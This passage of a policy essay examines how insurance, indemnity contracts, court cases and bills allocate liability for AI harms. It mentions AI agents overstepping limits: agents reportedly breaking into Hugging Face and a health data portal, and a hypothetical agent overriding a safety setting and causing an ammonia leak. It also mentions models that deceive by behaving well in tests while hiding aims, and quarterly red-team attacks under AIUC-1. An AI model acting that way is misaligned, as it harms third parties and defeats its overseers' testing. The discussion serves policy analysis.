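*The three Verisk forms and Berkley's exclusion.*

The Verisk forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Berkley's definition, which the law firm Jones Day reproduces in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter. Berkley also excludes claims that a policyholder failed to spot AI content made by somebody else, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

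The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" AI, even if AI played only a small part in the work. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, says that if a contractor used AI for one estimate and people did everything else, the insurer might still refuse a claim to which the estimate contributed. Jones Day says, however, that courts read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. By July 2026 no leading case had tested the new wording. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

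Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, defends them by arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the business at all. This is a reasonable argument for exclusions in general, but a blanket exclusion doesn't reward a business for choosing a safer model.

The claims behind the exclusions also have little to do with catastrophe. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The largest categories it lists are patent infringement, copyright infringement and violations of privacy or dignity.

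### Filings and adoption

In the United States, an "admitted" insurer generally has to file its policy wording with the regulator of each state where it sells. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state records up to July 31 and found 4,078 filings to exclude generative AI, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved most such requests.

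The 4,078 records could come from a fairly small number of insurers, because one insurer may file the same exclusion in dozens of states and for several kinds of policy. A filing in force lets the insurer attach the exclusion to policies but doesn't show that it has. AIG, for example, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed. The best support for the headline about "thousands of CGL policies" is the 2,369 filings, which don't show how many policies carry the exclusion.

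In July 2026 Lam didn't know how many insurers had adopted the Verisk forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected most kinds of policy to include some AI exclusion soon, but she thought some insurers might hold back for fear of losing customers, or cover AI for an extra premium. The records show that insurers want the option to exclude AI and that regulators usually grant it, but nobody has published a count of the policies that changed.

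Businesses that lose AI cover may struggle to replace it. When ISO excluded cyber risks from its standard policies, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no admitted policy that restores the AI cover. The available cover comes mostly from Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share unusual risks, and from a few specialists.

### Policies that cover AI

Testudo, which sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, designed a policy to cover much of what the Verisk forms exclude. It pays for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and data leaks caused by generative AI. But Big “I” reported before the launch that Testudo would not insure AI developers or companies that modify their models, since other technology policies already cover them. Testudo also promised not to put customers through time-consuming audits.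 That should make the policy easy to sell, but it means the insurer will know little about how a model behaves.

Armilla, another seller of Lloyd's policies, assesses an AI system before insuring it and has advertised coverage limits of up to \$25 million. Its policy can cover losses caused by a system getting worse. For example, a customer could claim for losses that resulted when a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

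Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured AI performance since 2018. Its specialists estimate from test data how often a model makes mistakes, and the policy pays if the model does worse than promised. For example, if a developer guarantees that its fraud detector will miss no more than 2% of frauds and it misses 3%, the insurance covers the cost of the extra 1%. This works well for a model whose future errors resemble its past ones, but the insurer would also charge a low premium for a deceptive model that behaved well during tests.

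AIUC-1 is the most demanding standard tied to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Dattani and Kvist co-founded, published it for AI agents in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A company must pass an audit to get the certificate, and to keep it must have independent testers attack its agent at least every three months. The testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, produce harmful content or use software tools without permission. The standard also includes safeguards against helping people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction.

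AIUC has offered certified companies up to \$50 million of cover. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, bought insurance for its agents in early 2026 after testers ran more than 5,000 simulated attacks on them.

The tests of tool use come closest to testing alignment, because an agent that exceeds its permissions isn't doing what its users intend. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face. But AIUC's testers examine a finished product in situations they have anticipated. They don't look for hidden aims, and neither AIUC-1 nor the other policies require a particular alignment method.

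AIUC revises its standard every few months, so it could require a proven alignment method long before a legislature passed a law. But its certificate applies to companies that sell agents, and most of them rent their models from a larger developer. These companies would have to pass the requirement on to the developer, which could ignore it if it had enough other business.

### Anthropic's prospectus and the size of the loss

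Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase highlighted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic also warns that its own insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

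Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, but better evidence of what insurance is available, since Anthropic knows what insurers have been willing to sell it.

Anthropic's insurance also didn't cover all of a much smaller loss, the \$1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors whose books it had copied, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Semafor reports that Anthropic would pay some of the money from its own funds.

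OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought up to \$300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. An executive at Aon, the broker that helped arrange the cover, later said that insurers could afford a loss of \$400 million or \$500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one developer's mistake.

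| Sum | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Armilla's advertised limit | 0.025 |
| AIUC's advertised limit | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's reported cover | Up to 0.3 |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | 1.5 |
| One very large data centre | 20–30 |
| Hurricane Katrina | 125 |
| Anthropic's cash | 131 |
| Imagined attack on nuclear plants | More than 240 |
| Covid pandemic, United States only | 16,000 |

*Insurance limits compared with a developer's money and the cost of real and imagined disasters.*

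The figure for nuclear plants comes from a government exercise in which insurers estimate the cost of a hypothetical terrorist attack. OpenAI's reported cover is about one eight-hundredth of that estimate, and is also less than the \$500 million of private insurance on a single American nuclear plant.

Data centres that run AI models are hard to insure fully, according to S&P Global, even though they are buildings with a known price. An engineered disease would be far worse for an insurer. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that an infectious release can cross borders and keep causing harm after the laboratory has stopped work. If one company supplied the AI model, another supplied the biological material and a third ran the experiment, it may be unclear whose policy should pay.

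Anthropic could pay a good deal itself. It had \$131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), but it had also committed to spending roughly \$800 billion on computing. Victims of a catastrophe would compete with its suppliers for the money.

### A mutual insurer for developers

If outside insurers won't cover the leading developers, the developers could insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, not an expert investigation of what went wrong.

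A mutual insurer, like Friedman's plan for shared liability, would give a developer with a proven method a reason to share it. Its members would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would, as the nuclear industry's peer reviewers do.

But an AI mutual would have only a handful of large members, and their models might share the same flaw. If five developers each committed \$20 billion, the fund would hold \$100 billion, less than half the loss in the nuclear exercise. The members are also competitors, so they may not want each other to inspect their models. They might agree on a standard lenient enough to suit everybody, and competition law may limit what they can agree on. A reckless developer could stay out unless the law or its customers required it to join.

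### Allen's and Carpenter's plans for better data

Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market, beginning with a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. More records would help insurers price common failures and avoid one of the mistakes of cyber insurance, where companies hid many attacks.

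An incident database might stay incomplete even if every company were honest, according to a critique published by the legal research group LawAI. If a criminal uses AI to find a software weakness and write an attack, the victim may never know that AI was involved. Even a complete record of past incidents would contain no catastrophe. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. His database could do that by making chatbots easier to insure, without giving developers any reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

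Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, thinks insurers should study disasters that haven't happened. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

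Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommend a similar exercise for AI. They argue that writing detailed scenarios would suggest safeguards even if the cost estimates were poor, and that repeating the exercise would teach insurers how to think about AI. The terrorism programme costs only \$4 million to \$7 million a year, and more than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017.

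One objection is that an AI disaster, unlike a bomb in one port, could spread around the world and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many AI disasters would take forms insurers already study, such as a cyberattack, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001. Others may fear that the exercise would make people more alarmed about AI, but Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to bring some discipline to the discussion and give less weight to the least plausible disasters. That seems doubtful if the Treasury picks the disaster and insurers only estimate its cost.

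The exercise also estimates only the size of the loss, not its probability, and an insurer needs both. A \$240 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has an expected cost of \$24 million a year, while a chance of 1 in 100 makes it \$2.4 billion. Without the probability, an insurer can't work out what premium to charge, or how much less to charge a developer that uses a proven alignment method.

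### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes too large for anyone else to cover, and charge each developer an annual fee based on the risk it creates. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff, using a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

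This deals directly with the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays before the disaster instead of after it. In the earlier example of a \$10 trillion catastrophe, the threat of a lawsuit was too weak to make the developer adopt a \$3 billion method. A fee equal to the full expected harm would be \$10 billion a year. If adopting the method removed the fee, the developer would save a net \$7 billion a year.

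The fee would be hard to set correctly. As with Weil's juries, an estimate of the risk that was five times too low would lead the developer to refuse the method. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a low estimate, and a government eager to win a technological race might accept one. Underpriced state insurance could then be worse than none, since it would reassure customers and investors without making anyone more careful. The government also couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that destroyed it, though the fee would still have given developers a reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

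The terrorism programme would be a poor model for collecting the money, because it recovers much of the government's spending after an attack through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. If AI insurance worked that way, businesses such as bakeries and hardware stores would help pay for a developer's mistake, and the developer would have little more reason than those businesses to avoid it.

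### Losing cover as a reason for caution

An exclusion makes a company pay for its own accidents, which should make it more careful. Insurers that gave silent cover (cover under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI) did not inspect the customer's AI, so ending that cover removes a subsidy but very little supervision. For a rich developer facing an ordinary lawsuit, an exclusion probably improves safety slightly.

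Having its own money at risk gives an AI developer much less reason to guard against catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost Anthropic its entire \$131 billion in cash, the threat of that loss alone would justify spending \$3 billion a year on an alignment method only if the method made the catastrophe about 2.3 percentage points less likely each year. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, so a smaller reduction would be enough. But a start-up with \$50 million in the bank has no such reason for caution, and without insurance it also has nobody checking its work.

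Trout (2025) expects insurers to improve companies that are judgment-proof, face strong competition or misjudge risks. AI developers fit all three descriptions. Another LawAI post gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covered the whole street would take it into account. The insurers now filing exclusions are declining to take on that role for AI.

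The exclusions could still put pressure on developers through their customers. If businesses avoided AI because they couldn't insure it, a method that led insurers to cover it again would increase sales. The developer with \$40 billion of revenue keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, so a \$3 billion method would pay for itself if it won back \$5 billion of business, or 12.5% of revenue. So far, few buyers seem to be avoiding AI. In a survey Rosanes cites of more than 1,000 leaders in the contracting business, the share reporting a measurable effect from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while insurers were filing to exclude it. Some of those leaders may not have known about the exclusions.

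AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars without adequate insurance, and no general law in the United States requires them to buy any. If insurers started to require a proven alignment method, a developer that refused to use it could keep operating uninsured.

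## Contracts that allocate AI liability

A large customer can ask a developer for an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs, so it doesn't need an insurer to make the developer pay for accidents. Developers avoid open-ended promises where they can, so the ones they do make are good evidence of what customers can get. Developers' published terms show what most customers get, but a bank that spends tens of millions of dollars on AI may negotiate better terms and keep them secret.

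### Anthropic's terms for businesses and consumers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in November 2026, contain one substantial promise, which is to defend paying customers against lawsuits alleging that Claude or its output violates someone's intellectual property, and to pay the judgment or an approved settlement. The promise also covers the data Anthropic used to train the model. It doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from material the customer supplied, changes the customer made to the output, or a use the customer should have known was infringing. The terms took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

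The customer bears the risk for almost everything else. Anthropic supplies Claude "as is", without promising that its output is accurate, and leaves the customer to decide when a person should check its work. Anthropic would owe at most the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It also excludes liability for some losses, including lost profits and lost data, so a company whose agent deleted its records might get no compensation for the records themselves.

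These limits apply to both negligence and strict product liability, so the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over which rule is better matters little to a customer that has signed the contract. Anthropic's liability is very limited even if Claude ruins the customer's business, but it is unlimited if Claude's output leads to a copyright claim against the customer, because the limits don't apply to the intellectual property indemnity.

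Customers also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator, without a jury or a class action. This weakens one way that courts could make a proven alignment method standard. Other developers would take a jury's verdict against a developer that skipped the method as a warning, but they and their customers might never learn of an arbitrator's decision.

Consumers get less protection. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October 8 of that year, users are responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf. Anthropic limits its liability to them to \$100 or their last six months of payments, whichever is greater, so somebody who pays \$20 a month could recover at most \$120. Consumers receive no indemnity, and they agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with their use of Claude. Some countries and states don't allow all of these limits.

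### Why copyright indemnities spread

Adobe offered an indemnity to business users of its image generator in June 2023. Microsoft made a similar promise for its AI assistants in September, followed by Google in October and OpenAI in November. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* adds Shutterstock and IBM to the list, and notes that these promises generally excluded users of free versions. Anthropic's promise took effect on January 1, 2024, for businesses that connected their software directly to Claude, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

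| Developer and date of terms | Claims the developer will pay for | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Copyright claims over its Copilot assistants and their output | Customer keeps the built-in filters on |
| Google, October 2023 | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Customer doesn't infringe on purpose |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Copyright claims over its business and developer products | Customer doesn't switch off safety features |
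| Anthropic, November 2026 | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Customer pays and follows the usage rules |
| Meta, for the open-weight model Llama 4, April 2025 | None | User must indemnify Meta |

*Promises to business customers. The 2023 entries describe the indemnities as first offered.*

In 2025, the standard business contracts of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also generally limited other claims to about a year's fees.

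Most of the large developers adopted the copyright promise within about seven months, whereas the three-point seat belt took 15 years to become standard in the front seats of American cars. A promise is much easier to copy than a piece of engineering, but customers also knew exactly what to ask for. Programmers had sued over Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in November 2022, and Getty Images had sued the company behind an image generator a few months later, so corporate lawyers could see that their own employers might be sued next. Microsoft presented its indemnity as a response to customers who had asked about this risk. Once it had made the offer, those lawyers had a reason to object to any rival's product that came without a matching one.

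The promise was also cheap, since copyright owners mostly sued the developers rather than their customers. As an illustration, if one business customer in 10,000 faced a \$1 million claim each year, the indemnity would cost the developer an average of \$100 per customer per year, and few sales teams would lose a large contract to save that amount.

Under Microsoft's condition, a customer that turned off the filters lost its protection, so it had a reason to leave them on. A developer could set the same condition for an alignment method that customers were able to disable.

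### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Copyright claims against the developers themselves have been expensive. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was lawful but that Anthropic had no right to take copies from pirate websites. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported that the company would pay at least $1.5 billion, plus interest, to avoid a trial in December.

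Another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about \$3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing then made the last \$450 million due within 30 days, as Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) explains. Anthropic's insurance hadn't fully covered the settlement, but the listing raised more than 50 times the whole settlement's cost.

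The authors had an advantage that most victims of AI would lack. American copyright law lets a court award between \$750 and \$150,000 for each work that somebody deliberately copies, without proof of the owner's losses. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about \$360 million and \$72 billion. Congress has not set similar damages for cases where an AI agent deletes a database, so the victim would have to prove the loss.

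The threat of liability changed how Anthropic obtained books even before the lawsuit. Alsup found that the company had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, and it then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The settlement later required the company to destroy the pirated files.

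It is less clear that the settlement changed what other developers do. OpenAI had started licensing news archives in 2023, so later licensing deals may just continue that trend. Even after settling, Anthropic still maintains in its prospectus that it acquired and used its data legally (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

The case should worry optimists in one respect, because it suggests that a developer could put off using a proven alignment method for as long as a lawsuit seemed remote. Anthropic, a company that advertises its caution, began by downloading more than seven million pirated copies of books, even though buying them was a simple and well-known precaution. At an illustrative \$20 each, that many books would have cost \$140 million before scanning, less than a tenth of the settlement.

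### Promises about what agents do

Anthropic warned investors that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). An agent might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The company also said its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It isn't settled whether the law will treat an agent's action as a product, a service or something else, or when an agent can commit its owner to a deal.

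Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. This could refer to the intellectual property indemnity in Anthropic's standard terms, which is uncapped, so the disclosure is weak evidence that any customer has persuaded Anthropic to accept unlimited liability for what an agent does.

The caps may not always hold. California law, which governs Anthropic's standard contracts with businesses outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate injury. A dispute over a similar cap arose in Georgia after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines put its losses at \$500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited any liability to less than \$10 million. In May 2025 a judge let Delta continue with a claim of gross negligence, which could get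 around the limit.

CrowdStrike's failure also shows why a developer would hesitate to promise customers unlimited coverage of losses caused by its agents. Copyright claims against customers would probably arrive a few at a time, but if one faulty model cost 10,000 customers \$10 million each, the developer would owe \$100 billion at once.

A limited promise is more realistic. In 2016 the security company SentinelOne offered to pay customers up to \$1 million if its software failed to stop ransomware. An AI developer could likewise offer to pay up to a fixed sum when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Such claims would be easy to identify, and large buyers already want protection. If one major developer made the offer, its rivals would face the same pressure as in 2023.

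Such a guarantee could help to spread a proven alignment method even if customers didn't understand the method. Suppose an agent built without the method has a 2% chance each year of causing a customer a \$10 million loss, and the method cuts this to 0.1%. Covering the whole loss would cost a developer that used the method \$10,000 a year per customer on average, and one that didn't \$200,000. If customers would pay an extra \$50,000 a year for the guarantee, only the developer that used the method could afford to sell it, so customers could tell which agent was safer by whether it came with the guarantee. This works for losses that happen often enough to affect a developer's accounts, but a developer whose model had a hidden aim that hadn't yet caused harm could sell the guarantee just as cheaply as one whose model was safe.

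A large customer could also ask a developer to warrant that it had applied the proven method to the model and had not undone the effect with later training. In its standard terms, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules. A warranty about the method would be a very small burden on an honest developer. If the developer made an innocent mistake, the usual liability cap might still limit what it owed, but if it knowingly lied, the customer could sue for fraud and the cap might not apply. This seems the easiest change for a customer to win, because it doesn't require the developer to insure anybody against a catastrophe.

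### One loss passed along a supply chain

Most businesses don't buy an agent directly from the company that trained the model. In a hypothetical example, a refrigerated warehouse pays an application provider \$300,000 a year for an agent that runs its cooling system. The provider pays a model developer \$1 million a year for the model underlying its product. One night the agent overrides a safety setting to save electricity, and ammonia leaks out and does \$20 million of harm to the neighbours.

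The neighbours sue the warehouse and win the full amount. The warehouse tries to recover the money from the provider, but their contract limits claims to a year's fees, so it gets \$300,000. The provider has a similar contract with the developer and recovers the \$300,000 it paid. The warehouse still has to pay \$19.7 million, and the developer pays only 1.5% of the loss. The contracts might even exclude the loss altogether if an arbitrator considered it too indirect.

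In theory, such limits needn't make agents less safe, even though they leave most of the loss with the customer, the company least able to change the model. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will agree on any precaution worth its cost, no matter whom the law makes liable. A warehouse that knew it might lose \$19.7 million would pay more for a safer agent. But it would have to know how likely the accident was and which agent was safer, the facts AI customers find hardest to learn.

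A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so the neighbours, who signed nothing, can sue the developer directly under tort law. The developer can't use the liability caps in its customer contracts against them. If they sue both the warehouse and the developer, and the court makes each pay half, the developer owes \$10 million on top of the \$300,000 it pays the provider.

The developer might then try to recover its share from the provider. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a business customer must indemnify Anthropic, also without a cap, against outsiders' claims related to data and instructions that the customer or its users provide, or to uses that break the rules. A developer with the same terms could argue that the agent acted on the provider's instructions, though the provider would answer that the model's own fault caused the leak. If the developer won and the provider had only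 \$2 million, the developer would recover that and still bear the other \$8.3 million.

| Who bears the loss | Neighbours sue only the warehouse | Neighbours also sue the developer | Provider must also indemnify the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 19.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Application provider | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Model developer | 0.3 | 10.3 | 8.3 |

*Illustrative final losses in millions of dollars, ignoring legal fees.*

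Third parties' right to sue gives the developer a far stronger reason to use a proven alignment method than its contract with the provider does. This right may matter more as agents do more work without supervision. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian health data portal. Patients whose records are in such a portal have no contract with the developer that could cap their claims.

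They would still have to persuade a court that the developer was responsible. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He left open whether an innocent user should pay when a tool does something nobody expected.

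## Court cases and bills on developer liability

The United States has no general statute on when an AI developer must pay for harm. Judges rely on ordinary tort law, mostly state law, and have had few chances to decide how it applies to AI. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots and teenage suicide.

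### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed their technology. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

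In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. A Politico writer, cited in slides from George Mason University (2026), called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". According to the lawyer Jamie Lanphear, American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which often prevented plaintiffs from relying on strict liability. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists Garcia's case among several recent ones that lean towards treating software as a product.

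Conway's distinction could be hard to apply in a case about alignment. A model's aims are visible only in what it writes and does, so lawyers would argue about whether a chatbot that encourages despair has a faulty design or has merely expressed a bad idea. Someone whose bank account was emptied by an agent should have an easier time, because it would be hard to argue that the transfer expressed an idea.

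In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard her claims. Conway's ruling is an early decision by one trial judge, and other judges may follow or ignore it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, even though OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. When OpenAI retired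 GPT-4o in February 2026, no court had decided whether the model was a product or whether it had caused his death.

OpenAI and Character Technologies both changed their products before any verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls about five weeks later. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors when Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably sped up these changes, though regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies.

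This is some of the best evidence that courts can influence AI developers, but Character Technologies gave up fairly little by making the changes, since it said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. An age limit also only keeps a faulty model away from some of the people it might hurt, whereas an alignment method would have to correct the fault.

Character Technologies has since become an example of the judgment-proof problem. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists its bankruptcy among the news of October 2026. An American bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against the company, and victims have to share its remaining assets with other creditors. Garcia had also sued Google, which could easily pay, but most victims of a small developer will not have a second defendant that can pay.

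### Two claims that courts decided

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the journalist hadn't believed the story and that Walters had suffered no loss. The judge also found no negligence, noting an expert's evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. The judge declined to treat releasing an error-prone system as careless in itself.

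That reasoning would help a developer that had adopted a proven alignment method. It would also make Ramakrishnan's argument harder to use, which is that a court could find a developer careless for releasing a dangerous model no matter how many precautions it took. But this was one trial judge's view in a case about a harmless falsehood, and a judge might be less forgiving after a serious accident.

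The largest award so far came from a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida while its driver was looking for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury put their losses at \$129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, or about \$43 million. The jury added \$200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

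The verdict against Tesla shows that a jury will punish a company for an automated system's design even when a careless person was mostly to blame. The punitive award was about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the losses. Weil's scheme for near misses would need punitive awards hundreds or thousands of times the losses.

### Enacted law in California and the European Union

California passed AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The website Humanoid Liability points out that defendants keep their other defences. They can still argue that they used ordinary care, that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly at fault.

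California's AB 316 would prevent a developer that had skipped a proven alignment method from blaming the model. The law doesn't create strict liability, so a developer that had properly applied the method could still tell the jury that it had. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break certain safety rules, with minimum damages of \$1,000 per violation.

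The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. If ammonia from the refrigerated warehouse hurt the neighbours, they could claim under the directive, but the company running the warehouse could not claim for its own losses.

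Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume its product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may only need to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. These presumptions make it less necessary to prove what happened inside a neural network, although the company can try to rebut them.

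Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's safer model wouldn't settle a case. But as more companies adopted a proven alignment method, the public would become entitled to expect it, and a model without it would look defective. The directive also generally excuses a company if the science of the day couldn't have revealed the defect. A reliable test for misalignment would remove that excuse for every developer, including those that had never run the test.

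The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depended on fault. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product directive, such as a business's claim for financial losses, still depend on each country's law.

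### Proposals in the United States

Several American proposals would give victims new rights, but none is law. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Harm | Standard | Would using a proven method be a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, introduced September 2025 | Developers, and sometimes the businesses that deploy AI | Injury, property damage, financial loss, harm to reputation and some manipulation | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Against negligence claims only |
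| Hawley–Murphy bill, introduced October 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Recklessness, in Hawley's description | Probably |
| CLAIM Act, draft of October 2026 | Developers | Harm to third parties | Strict liability | No |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes | Strict liability | No |

*The main proposals. In the last column, "no" means that a careful developer would still pay for any harm its model caused.*

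The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), would define AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. Durbin and Hawley stress in their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the bill doesn't prescribe any steps for developers. They expect the threat of lawsuits to be enough.

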